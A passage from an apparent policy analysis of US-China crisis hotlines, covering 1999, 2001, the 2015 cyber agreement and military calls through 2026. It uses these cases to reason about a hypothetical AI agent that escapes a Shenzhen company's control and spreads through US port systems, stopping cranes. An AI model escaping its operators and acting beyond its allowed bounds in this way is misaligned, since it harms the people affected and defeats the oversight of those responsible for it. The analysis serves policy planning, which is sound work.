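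Tang's memoir supports this. The party leadership, which Tang calls "the Center", issued instructions on both the overall approach and the tactics, and Zhou followed them in the first meeting with Prueher. Tang was in France and heard about the collision from the Chinese ambassador there. It was afternoon in Nice, six hours behind Beijing, so at least nine hours had passed since the collision. The ambassador also told him that Beijing was preparing a stern protest, so China's position was taking shape before its foreign minister knew about the collision.

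The position rested on the military's report that the American plane had suddenly veered into a Chinese fighter that was flying normally. Tang repeated this account to journalists in Paris on 2 April, a day before Zhou gave him a full briefing.

Prueher, who had been a naval aviator, saw a flaw in the story. The Chinese media had described the two planes as flying side by side, 300 metres apart and at about the same speed. Prueher explained at the ministry that if the EP-3 had turned towards the fighter, the fighter would have flown another 300 metres forward by the time the EP-3 reached its path. Moriarty remembers the Chinese audience sitting in four rows. The top two were muscular men in leather jackets, whom he took for military officers, and they showed no reaction. The diplomats in the bottom two looked shocked, and he was convinced they had just realised the PLA had deceived them.

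Facial expressions are weak evidence for this. But even if Moriarty was right, the diplomats could not have said anything different, because Jiang had publicly blamed the United States on 3 April. The first report had become the national position within a day or two, and no Chinese official could then correct it without contradicting the country's leader. Tang was still giving the military's version eight years later.

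Communication between Hainan and Beijing was also poor. Ted Gong, an American consular officer on the island, recalled that the Chinese officials he met said they had no telephone line to Beijing and did not know exactly what was happening there.

In Swaine's general account of these problems, fragmented systems keep accurate information from leaders, frightened subordinates hold back bad news, and military and civilian intelligence agencies withhold information from each other. Leaders short of time then rely on existing plans and procedures. Swaine adds that each government tends to assume that the other's actions are coordinated. The broken promise about visiting the crew shows why this assumption is dangerous. The promise seems to have come from a ministry that could not give orders to the PLA, but in Washington it could easily look like a trick by hostage-takers.

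Swaine, however, ranks the beliefs of political elites first among the things that make crises hard to manage, domestic politics second and decision-making structures third. In 1999 China had sided with Yugoslavia and saw NATO as an aggressor, so its leaders were inclined to believe that the bombing was deliberate. Even a well-informed Chinese official with full authority to speak might have given an unfriendly answer.

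### Whether the silence was a choice

The rival explanation is that Jiang could have talked but preferred not to. The best evidence comes from Ni, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, who records that Jiang spoke by telephone with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, on 10 May 1999, the same day the White House said it was waiting to hear from Jiang. The next day Jiang met Yeltsin's envoy in Beijing. Evidently, Jiang was able to speak by telephone, had a position on the bombing, and was willing to discuss it with a foreign leader.

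Some outsiders thought that Beijing was exploiting the crisis. A New York Times commentary (1999) accused the Chinese government of busing students to the American embassy. Wagener (2000), in *Die Bombardierung der chinesischen Botschaft in Belgrad*, argues that Chinese leaders saw the bombing as an opportunity and a political instrument. A less cynical explanation is that Jiang could not be seen talking to Clinton while the public was furious. The Los Angeles Times reported that the protests died down on 11 May as news of Clinton's apology spread, and Jiang agreed to talk two days later.

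Chinese scholars also describe a sequence that officials follow deliberately. Wang Jisi and Xu Hui, as summarised by Swaine, trace Chinese crisis behaviour to a maxim from Mao's time, "on just grounds, to our advantage, and with restraint". China first protests strongly and demands an apology. It then accepts a compromise, presents it at home as a success, and returns to normal relations without formally accepting the American explanation. Both crises followed this pattern closely, and a friendly telephone call before the apology would have been out of place. Ni likewise describes the 2001 settlement as an American apology in exchange for the crew's release, and regards it as a sign that the two countries were learning to manage crises.

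Wilder interpreted the 2001 silence similarly at the time. CIA analysts told the White House that Jiang needed about a week of public mourning for the pilot before making a deal. They noticed that Chinese censors were deleting calls to attack American missions, and reasoned that Jiang was unlikely to have left for Latin America if he expected a serious confrontation.

The two explanations apply to different parts of the crises. During the first ten hours in 2001, the ministry was empty, the foreign minister was changing planes in France, and the leaders were apparently out of town, so the early silence does not look strategic. Once the leadership had given its instructions, Jiang's silence was a choice, as it was in 1999 by 10 May at the latest. Later calls also suggest that he chose not to talk. He accepted a call from Clinton about Taiwan in July 1999, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's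 *The Solemn Position of the Chinese Government on the Taiwan Question*. On 12 September 2001, the day after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, he spoke with Bush by telephone and offered help, which shows that the Chinese system could arrange a call between presidents within about a day when there was no quarrel to settle first.

### The first hours of an AI incident

The physical damage in both crises was done within moments. Six days of silence in 1999 harmed relations between the two countries but did not add to that damage. An AI agent in port computers would keep spreading during a delay, so a ten-hour wait like the one in 2001, which was mostly an annoyance then, could account for most of the harm.

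Suppose Beijing handled the stopped cranes as it handled the collision. Morning at the American ports is evening in China, so the first request for help would arrive after office hours. Around ten hours later, a Chinese diplomat would receive the American ambassador and read out a position. It would probably be based on what the company in Shenzhen had told its regulator, and the company would have every reason to say that foreign hackers had taken over its agent. If a senior leader then repeated this claim in public, Chinese engineers who discovered that the agent had escaped by itself would be in the same situation as the diplomats in the bottom two rows.

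The port case differs from both precedents in that the victim would be the United States. In 1999 and 2001, China regarded itself as the victim and was waiting for an apology. Beijing might be quicker to call if it had something to explain, as Clinton was after the bombing. But the 2001 collision suggests otherwise, since American officials were sure that the Chinese pilot had caused it and Beijing never conceded this.

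Pre-approved forms like those of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would help, because the person who answers would need permission only to exchange facts, not to explain or apologise. Swaine mentions a similar procedure from unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese, in which the two sides would tell each other the time and place of a military incident, exactly what happened and whether there were casualties. For the ports, the equivalent would be the time the first machine failed, the network addresses the agent was using, and any known way to block it. Marc Grossman, a senior State Department official in 2001, recalled Powell's rule that the first report is always wrong. The form could therefore state that everything on it was provisional, which would make it easier to correct later.

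Such a form would not have persuaded Jiang to take Clinton's call, but it might have worked while he refused, as the assurances about embassy security did. It would be less useful if the PLA held the facts. Koh and Elmgren want civilian agencies to run the channel, but in 2001 a civilian ministry could not even get American officials into a military guesthouse.

### What has changed in Beijing

China has since reorganised its security institutions. In November 2013 the Communist Party announced a National Security Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, to coordinate the country's security agencies. In principle its staff could compare the PLA's account of an incident with a civilian one before the leadership accepts either. This would address the worst failure of 2001. But the commission works in secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it does this, or how quickly. Better coordination at the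 top also does not give a duty officer permission to talk to foreigners.

Other changes may speed up the response in the first few hours. Gong believes that local officials now have the connections to Beijing that they lacked on Hainan. Koh and Elmgren note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. If the plan works as intended, even a Sunday alert about a runaway agent should at least reach officials who have a procedure for it.

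The veterans of 2001 are more worried about the leadership. Wilder says Chinese leaders still will not talk during such a crisis, and he expects a similar collision would go much worse today because the two governments trust each other less. Moriarty points out that Jiang led a collective, while Xi decides alone, and wonders who would tell Xi an unpleasant truth. One dominant leader could settle a position faster than a committee if someone was willing to alert him. But officials who are afraid to bring him bad news would be even more afraid to share it with Americans first.

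## The 2015 cyber agreement and its hotline

In September 2015 the two governments made a standing promise that their police and security agencies would answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases, whereas in 1999 and 2001 Washington was trying to reach Chinese leaders and diplomats about a single event each time. The cybercrime hotline that Freeman and McFarland list came out of the 2015 agreement. It is the closest precedent for an AI channel, because hacking can also start in a private company and leave investigators unsure who ordered it.

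Beijing had been wary of such arrangements. A 2011 commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggested that Chinese officials may have resisted a cyber hotline because they did not know who on their side should answer it. The two countries started a working group on cybersecurity, but China shut it down in 2014 after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking into American companies (Pennington, *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China*, 2014). Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping revived the effort during Xi's state visit to Washington in 2015.

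### A duty to answer

Under the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), each government should respond promptly when the other asks for information or help over malicious cyber activity. If the activity comes from its territory, a government should cooperate with requests to investigate, collect electronic evidence and limit the harm, and should report on its progress. National law limits these commitments, and the text sets no deadline. In a separate, better-known clause, both governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their companies.

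The duty to answer requests for help would work well in the case of the stopped cranes, because Washington could make such a request without accusing anyone. It would only have to show that the intrusion was coming from computers in China.

Ministers were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security would lead for the United States. An official of ministerial rank would lead for China, joined by the Ministry of Public Security (the national police), the Ministry of State Security (the main civilian intelligence agency), the justice ministry and the internet regulator.

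Under this arrangement, officials would use the hotline only to escalate problems that came up while one side was responding to a request. Beijing Review (2015) reported that it would connect ministers and vice-ministers. An American investigator would therefore send an ordinary request first, and a minister would use the hotline only if the request stalled. This process is sensible for a fraud case, which can take months anyway, but too slow for an uncontrolled AI agent in a port's network.

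### From promise to working link

The hotline took nearly a year to start operating. At the first meeting, on 1 December 2015, ministers approved guidelines on what a request should contain and how soon the other side should answer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They left the hotline's scope and procedures for later. In April 2016 officials held a tabletop exercise, talking through hypothetical incidents to learn what each agency on both sides would do.

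At their second meeting, in June 2016, the two sides agreed on the hotline's procedures in a work plan and promised to test it before September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). By then they had set up only temporary email addresses, which Suzanne Spaulding, a senior homeland security official, told reporters she was "very pleased to have", according to Reuters' *U.S. sees progress in latest cyber talks with China* (2016). Other American officials implied that China was not serious about doing more than attending talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline*.

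Sources disagree about when the hotline opened. CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* dates the launch to the third meeting, in December 2016. But according to *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (Segal, 2016), the Ministry of Public Security had reported in August that the line was running. August is more likely, because the two sides decided at the December meeting to "continue to use" the hotline, as recorded in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). That phrase is almost the only public evidence that anyone used the hotline. Neither government seems to have published the date or subject of any call, or the result of the planned test.

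The email addresses, which some had mocked, were busier. *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2017) reports that Chinese participants in an unofficial meeting in January 2017 said the two governments had used email to handle more than 2,000 incidents, mainly botnets (networks of hijacked computers), counterfeit sites and website vulnerabilities. That is nine or ten incidents a day if the exchange began in June. The figure comes only from the Chinese side and does not show how many messages led to action. However, Segal's *Cyber Week in Review* (2016) notes that Chinese media had already reported joint work to take down botnet servers and catch people suspected of sharing child abuse images.

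| Part | Agreed | Set up | Use on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests | September 2015, with guidelines that December | Regular status reports on cases by December 2016 | Botnet and child abuse cases in 2016; a refused or ignored request in 2017 |
| Ministerial dialogue | September 2015 | December 2015 | Three meetings by December 2016, then one of a successor dialogue |
| Email for technical data | During 2015–16 | Temporary addresses by June 2016 | Over 2,000 incidents by January 2017, according to Chinese participants |
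| Hotline | September 2015, with procedures in June 2016 | August 2016 | No identifiable call |

### Asking a suspect for help

Botnets are easy to cooperate on because neither government wants them. The harder cases were those in which Americans suspected the Chinese state itself.

One of these came up at the first meeting. Hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, the American government's personnel agency, and exposed information on more than 22 million current and former government workers. American officials privately blamed Beijing. After the meeting, China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that an investigation had found a criminal case and no state involvement, and the Washington Post reported that China had arrested a handful of hackers, according to Lawfare, a legal website. By calling the breach a crime, Beijing made it a proper subject for a dialogue on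 cybercrime and also denied responsibility. The arrangement gave Washington no way to check whether Beijing's account was true.

In April 2017, Presidents Trump and Xi replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met on 4 October. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017), the two sides declared all the earlier documents still valid and described the hotline as a way to handle urgent problems in significant incidents, at leadership or working level. This mandate suited emergencies better than the old one because neither side had to wait for a request to stall before using the hotline.

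As part of that dialogue, the Justice Department asked China to investigate Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, and to stop its hacking. A grand jury had already charged three people from the company in a sealed indictment. A spokesperson told CyberScoop for *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets* that the department "received no meaningful response". It made the charges public on 27 November, less than eight weeks after the meeting. The spokesperson said the department had used "the established mechanism" but did not specify whether that included the hotline.

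China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the situation. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Hacking* (2017) reported that Boyusec had been struck off the company register on 17 November. That could mean someone in China had acted on the American request without admitting it, or that the owners were covering their tracks.

Private researchers linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security, though the indictment did not. If the researchers were right, the Americans were asking for help from a government whose intelligence agency employed the hackers. The ministry had also helped run the channel. One of its vice-ministers, Su Deliang, attended the December 2016 meeting, according to the Chinese account by Zhou (2016).

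### How the arrangement lapsed

Nobody announced an end to the arrangement, but the planned meetings became less frequent. The presidents had promised two a year. By December 2016 ministers were recommending one, and in October 2017 they only hoped to make another possible in 2018. The new dialogue also covered deportations, drugs and fugitives alongside cybersecurity.

No second round seems to have followed. In July 2018, as new American tariffs on Chinese goods were taking effect, Chinese officials told the American researcher James Lewis that senior US officials were interested in resuming talks on cybersecurity, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018), so the talks had evidently stopped by then. That October, the Taipei Times (2018) reported that experts described the 2015 understanding as withering away. The hotline may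 have kept working, but the ministerial meetings meant to review its use had stopped.

### Whether the channel reduced hacking

Chinese commercial hacking did decline. FireEye, an American security company, counted 60 network compromises in February 2013 by the China-based groups it tracked, and fewer than ten in May 2016. The channel cannot have caused most of this decline, because the hotline opened only after May 2016 and the email addresses were still temporary that June.

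Segal attributes the decline in Chinese hacking to American pressure, including the 2014 charges and hints of sanctions before the summit, and to changes inside China, where Xi was fighting corruption and bringing military hacking under central control. Some of the decline may be an illusion. American officials thought the remaining attacks were more focused, and the security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

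Experts also disagreed about whether China kept its promise not to steal. Christopher Painter, who had been the State Department's top cyber official, told Mitchell in 2018 that the agreement had affected Chinese behaviour, while the US trade representative's office accused China of violating it. Goldsmith and Williams (2017), in *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail “Norm” Against Commercial Espionage*, doubted that the two governments had ever understood its terms the same way, since China counts economic security as part of national security. The channel itself contributed joint work on botnets and ordinary crime, which is useful but does not address the kind of incident that could cause a crisis.

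### The warning to Moscow in 2016

The United States had set up a comparable link with Russia two years earlier, and there is much better evidence of what passed over it. The White House's *FACT SHEET* of June 2013 describes three connections. Technical teams would exchange data on malicious software, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal questions about serious incidents, and a voice line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. The Centers were already staffed around the clock, so the two governments avoided the months that Washington and Beijing later spent arranging email addresses.

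On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, Washington used the Centers' link to warn Moscow against interfering. According to NBC News, the message included a statement that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace. The Americans wrote it on a template designed for crisis communication, according to VOA's *Kremlin*.

The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the two sides had exchanged eight messages, four each, and that only three of the eight had any substance. After its warning, Washington sent technical details of the hacking. Moscow denied any connection to it and said Russia had been a victim of some of the same activity.

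Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that the administration used the line to remove an excuse, because Russian officials often complained that Washington did not raise such matters through official channels. The message achieved that limited aim. Rice also believed that Russia could have done more to disrupt the election but chose not to. She took this as a sign that American deterrence had some effect, though she could not be certain. Even if she was right, the effect may have come from other warnings. Obama had confronted President Putin in person in September, and Rice had handed the Russian ambassador a more specific written threat on 7 October.

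One intelligence official called the hotline message "muddled" because it set no clear limit and named no consequences. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a post on the blog Electrospaces, objects that the link was meant for technical information about intrusions that might be mistaken for attacks, and that a warning should have gone through another channel. This criticism is fair, because Washington had already decided who was responsible. The Russian staff had no misunderstanding to clear up, and their only useful reply would have been to admit responsibility.

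### Lessons for an AI channel

The United States and China cooperated on matters such as botnets, where neither had to admit guilt to help. When the United States accused Russia in 2016, Moscow denied the accusation. An AI channel should therefore separate a request to stop an intrusion from a claim about who caused it, which needs more evidence. A list of network addresses and connection times should be enough for Beijing to have the company's servers disconnected, but Beijing is unlikely to accept blame on the basis of any log file.

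The December 2015 guidelines are a useful model for the first kind of request because they settled what it should contain before any dispute arose. For AI, a request could include a copy of any code the agent left behind and the name of the model it was running on, if known. Agreeing on blame will be much harder. At the January 2017 meeting, Chinese participants were unconvinced by the American evidence against Russia. Some were interested in having a neutral third party judge who was behind an attack, but it would probably reach its verdict long after the ports had reopened.

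Police agencies are an awkward choice to run the channel. They are trained to look for a culprit, and there may not be one when an agent escapes through bad engineering. The company's engineers would also be slower to explain their mistake to someone who could arrest them. On the American side, the department that asked for help with Boyusec was already preparing to prosecute, so Chinese officials had reason to fear that anything they sent would end up in court. The technical teams in the 2013 agreement with Russia would be better at handling the first exchange. The police could be available when someone has to force a company to act, because they have powers that diplomats lack. Officers from the Ministry of Public Security could enter the company in Shenzhen and seize its records that night.

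Neither country's armed forces were among the agencies listed at the 2015 meeting. If the PLA were using the company as cover, the Chinese officials on the hotline might not know it or might not be free to say so.

Either government can let the channel lapse, which is the hardest weakness to fix by design. China closed the working group in 2014 over an indictment, and the dialogue that replaced it faded within about three years. Both depended on senior officials agreeing to meet. Technical staff can exchange email without a minister's visit, and botnets harm both countries whatever the state of relations, so these technical exchanges had the best chance of surviving the trade dispute. Neither government appears to have published a figure after January 2017 that would show whether they did.

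## Military calls answered, refused and restored, 2020 to 2026

The public record contains almost nothing about calls on the cybercrime hotline. More is known about the military line, the DTL, because General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, had to explain two of his calls on it to Congress. Both calls got through, and in both Milley told his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, that the United States was not going to attack.

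### The reassurances of 2020 and 2021

In the autumn of 2020, Chinese leaders feared that the United States would attack before its presidential election on 3 November. Neither side fired a shot, but Swaine counts the episode among the serious crises between the two countries.

Milley later described the events in a memo for Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. In July 2020 each government closed one of the other's consulates, and in August an American cabinet member visited Taiwan. By mid-September PLA officials said their leaders suspected a plot to provoke a conflict. A month later they accused the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. The rumoured targets were islands there that China claims, according to The Star's *China-US tension* (2020).

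On 22 October the defense secretary, Mark Esper, told Milley to contact Li. Milley's staff passed the request to the defense attaché at the American embassy in Beijing on 26 October, and the generals spoke on 30 October. Milley wrote that he had no other way of reaching the PLA, and that arranging a call with Li took days or even weeks. This one took four days from the request, twice as long as the two militaries' rules recommend in a crisis.

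The two generals spoke by secure video over the DTL. Only they appeared on screen, but eight other people sat in with Milley, according to Good Morning America's *Top general defends calls to China* (2021).

It is hard to tell how much difference the call made. The day before, on 29 October, a PLA spokesman said publicly that Esper had assured China that the United States had no plans to start a crisis. Beijing must already have received the assurance by another route, perhaps a video call on 20 October between the Pentagon's top China official and a PLA officer. The two militaries had also just held the first meeting of their Crisis Communications Working Group, a forum for discussing how to talk in an emergency. Hearing the assurance again from Milley may have made it more believable.

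Milley wanted another call soon after the election, and on 3 November his staff proposed 18 November, but the call did not take place. In December the PLA refused to attend a meeting under the MMCA. On 31 December the PLA asked for a call with Milley on either 8 or 15 January.

The two sides arranged the generals' call of 8 January 2021 before rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January. They settled the date on 4 January, and Milley's staff went over the talking points with civilian officials on 5 January. The riot may still have changed what Li wanted to ask.

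By 30 January there were reports that the PLA was lowering its combat readiness, which is consistent with the calls having calmed Beijing. But the PLA might have stood down without them, since the election that had worried Chinese leaders was long over and Joe Biden had been president for ten days.

### Why the calls were controversial in Washington

Both calls became a scandal in September 2021, when the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described them in the book *Peril*. They wrote that Milley had promised to warn Li if the United States was going to attack (OPB, *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid conflict*, 2021), and they called the conversations secret (DW, *US General defends calls with Chinese military*, 2021). Some Republicans accused Milley of bypassing the civilian leadership and called for his resignation (The Washington Times, 2021).

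Milley replied that he had been certain Trump would not order an attack and had wanted Li to know it. He told a House committee, "I'm not going to tip off any enemy" about an actual plan, according to Task & Purpose (2021). Axios' *Milley says top Trump officials knew of calls to Chinese counterpart* (2021) reported his testimony that he had coordinated both calls with the defense secretary's staff before and after they took place.

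Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary in January 2021, said he had never authorised secret calls. According to Milley's memo, Miller had approved in mid-December a general plan for contacts with China that made calls by Milley a priority, and Miller's staff helped prepare the January call. The memo does not record that Miller personally approved that call, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

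Political opponents could accuse an American official on an AI channel of helping an enemy, as Milley was accused. If an American company's AI agent escaped into Chinese networks, for example, someone in Washington would have to tell Beijing how to block it. Milley could point to written guidance, the colleagues in the room and the summaries he sent round afterwards. Staff on an AI channel would need the same protection, or they might hesitate as long as their Chinese counterparts.

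### The talks China cancelled in 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China regards the self-governing island as its own territory and had warned against the visit. It began large military exercises, and on 5 August its foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures.

Three of these eight measures affected the armed forces. China cancelled talks between theatre commanders, who run each military's operations in a region. It also cancelled the MMCA meetings and the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between defence officials, according to Axios' *Biden and Xi prepare to restart military-to-military channels* (2023). The other five suspended cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change.

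China's foreign ministry said the country took the measures because Pelosi had ignored its protests. The defence ministry added that Washington had created the tension and that communication required sincerity. The White House called the measures irresponsible. American officials also suspected that China was using the visit as an excuse to end contacts already strained by sanctions and other disputes, according to the Federal Times.

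The eight measures suspended standing dialogues but did not shut down any telephone line, and the DTL remained available. Press reports that week said Chinese officers were not returning calls from Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. But Austin and the Chinese defense minister met in person that November, less than four months later.

The five civilian measures matter more for an AI channel because they show that having civilian agencies run it, as Koh and Elmgren want, would not have protected it in August 2022. China suspended climate talks that month even though they were as unrelated to Taiwan as a runaway AI agent would be.

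### The call China declined in 2023

In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. Beijing expressed regret and said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, which the wind had blown off course. Washington said it was a spy balloon. On 4 February an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina, and within hours Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, over the DTL.

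Wei declined the call. China's defence ministry said this was because the United States had used force against a civilian airship and had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. The Pentagon replied that open lines between the militaries are especially important at such moments.

The 2023 case is much better evidence of a refusal than anything from 1999 or 2001, when it is doubtful that anyone tried the leaders' hotline. The Americans made a request, the Chinese side received it, and China's defence ministry publicly explained why it refused. Nobody appears to have tried the leaders' hotline in 2023 either.

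The two foreign ministries were still in touch. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had spoken by phone with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, the day before the shootdown. But Blinken had also postponed a visit to Beijing because of the balloon, so Washington was withholding some contact too.

The balloon is a useful comparison for an AI accident because Beijing offered an innocent explanation early and Washington did not accept it. Milley said later that year that it was a spy balloon, but that it had sent no intelligence back to China and that high winds may well have carried it off course. If so, Beijing was telling the truth about the accident, but its lie about the balloon's purpose made that account hard to believe. The same could happen in the port case if the agent really had escaped but the company in Shenzhen also did work for the PLA. Chinese officials would then have to reveal the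 connection or risk the Americans discovering it and dismissing everything else they had said.

### The seat-belt argument

Chinese officials have compared crisis mechanisms to seat belts that make speeding drivers feel safe enough to go faster. Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* takes its title from this comparison.

In this comparison the United States is the driver. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, and Chinese forces do not routinely patrol near California. A collision is therefore most likely to happen near China, as a result of US operations that Beijing considers threatening and unnecessary. If the two militaries had a reliable way to settle such accidents, Washington could run more patrols at less risk. Doubt about whether anyone will answer gives Americans a reason to stay further away.

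Zhou Bo, by then retired from the PLA, told the South China Morning Post that if the Americans did not want accidents, they should stay away or fly less. He called it a double standard to want to come without any risk of an accident. He also said that nobody wants a collision, and that it was unclear how the two countries would resolve a crisis caused by a collision.

China can also withhold military talks as a punishment. The Pentagon badly wants them, so refusing lets China show its anger without using force or giving up any trade. China has done this since at least the 1990s. Carnegie Endowment (2021) lists the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and the crises of 1999 and 2001 among the occasions when China suspended crisis channels.

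The United States replies that the patrols are legal and will continue whether or not China answers its calls. Cutting communication would then make the patrols more dangerous but no less frequent, and a collision could kill Chinese pilots as well as American ones. The Federal Times reported that American officials also pointed to Syria, where American and Russian commanders continued to use a telephone line to keep their forces apart even while Washington was arming Ukraine.

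The suspension of most military talks for over a year after August 2022 was a rough test of the Chinese argument. American patrols continued, so the suspension does not seem to have deterred them. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of its aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. That figure does not prove the American case, because the count starts in 2021, before China cancelled any talks, and comes from the government that wanted them restored.

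Economists made a similar argument about real seat belts in the 1970s. Later studies mostly found that belts save lives overall, because drivers do not speed up enough to cancel the benefit. Reliable military calls probably would not increase patrols enough to cancel their benefit either, because the patrols depend much more on American strategy than on whether a Chinese officer will answer.

The seat-belt argument would apply to an American drone that malfunctioned near the Chinese coast, but hardly to the stopped cranes, where the damage is in the United States and the agent came from Shenzhen. Beijing could still use silence as punishment just as effectively in the port case, because that only requires Washington to want an answer. If the cranes stopped a week after a large American arms sale to Taiwan, Beijing might be tempted to make Washington wait.

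### From the 2023 summit to the 2026 memorandum

China cancelled military talks with the United States in August 2022. In June 2023 its new defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet Austin in Singapore while he remained under American sanctions. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in California that November, but calls between commanders had still not resumed by May 2024, when Austin met Li's successor, Dong Jun, in Singapore. Austin said afterwards that the calls would resume "in the coming months", according to Teng and Abbugao (2024).

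In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, according to The Watch, a US military magazine. The presidents had agreed to such talks ten months earlier.

A senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute told Semafor that PLA officers at every level need the same approval from Beijing. If so, even commanders who know each other could not avoid the slow approval process. A call to a commander would be no faster than a call to the defence ministry, though the commander might know more about what had happened.

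*China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos in November 2024, the first breakdown in the talks in a year. China blamed American support for Taiwan. This time, lower-level talks continued. Officers held MMCA talks in Shanghai in April 2025, the same month the two governments were raising tariffs on each other to extreme levels. That is encouraging for an AI channel run by specialists, although the 2022 cancellations included this kind of meeting.

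The Watch judged that the revived talks had not given the two militaries a reliable way to communicate in a crisis. It quoted Kurt Campbell, a former senior American diplomat, who wrote in October 2025 that China had resisted codifying "even basic rules of the road". The two countries agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, so Campbell's claim is too strong in general, but it is fairer as a description of crises. Swaine points out that the existing agreements are meant to prevent accidents between forces on routine operations, and do not cover the national leaders who would make the main decisions in a crisis.

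Trump returned to office in January 2025. That autumn his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dong in Malaysia and announced that they had agreed to restore military channels, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China*. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). They announced this agreement together with the AI incident channel. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

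The Crisis Communications Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official, led the US delegation, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the PLA's. They discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth, six years after the first.

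Neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December 2026. The Russian magazine Profile, summarising a South China Morning Post report, said that the two sides were still negotiating in mid-November and that disagreements within the American administration were slowing them down. If so, Beijing was not the main obstacle this time. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

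Routine contacts continued. Naval officers held the annual MMCA meeting in Shanghai that same week, reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules, and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

### Hotlines with the Philippines and Japan

China's neighbours have also reported unanswered calls. In January 2023 China and the Philippines agreed on a direct line between their foreign ministries for incidents at sea. That August a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannon at Philippine boats taking supplies to an outpost in the South China Sea. The Philippine foreign ministry said it had tried the line for several hours during the incident and could not reach anyone.

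The ship probably didn't use its water cannon by accident, since it was enforcing a Chinese claim. Answering the call would not have cleared up a misunderstanding, and Manila might have asked China to stop. Manila evidently still thought a line was worth having, since the two countries agreed in July 2024 on new lines between representatives of their leaders and between their foreign ministries, and planned another between their coast guards.

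Japan and China opened a military hotline in 2023. On 6 December 2025, fighters from a Chinese aircraft carrier aimed their radar at Japanese fighters near Okinawa, an act pilots can take as preparation for an attack. Japanese media later reported that Tokyo had tried the hotline and got no answer. The two governments were already in a bitter dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

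China said that one of its warships had radioed a Japanese ship about the flight training beforehand, and it released a recording. Japan acknowledged the radio message but said that it had lacked the details needed to avoid danger. If both reports are accurate, the two ships' crews managed to talk on the day that the defence hotline failed. They could exchange a routine notice without settling what their governments thought of each other.

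### A tally of the known attempts

The table lists the known American and Chinese attempts to make contact during periods of tension from 2020 to 2024. It leaves out routine calls and the talks that followed the 2023 summit.

| Date | Contact | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | DTL call, Milley and Li | United States | Took place after four days |
| November 2020 | DTL call, Milley and Li | United States | Did not take place |
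| December 2020 | MMCA meeting | United States | China refused to attend |
| January 2021 | DTL call, Milley and Li | China | Took place after eight days |
| August 2022 | Calls from Austin and Milley | United States | Not returned, according to press reports |
| February 2023 | DTL call, Austin and Wei | United States | China declined |
| June 2023 | Meeting in Singapore | United States | China declined |
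| November 2024 | Meeting in Laos | United States | China declined |

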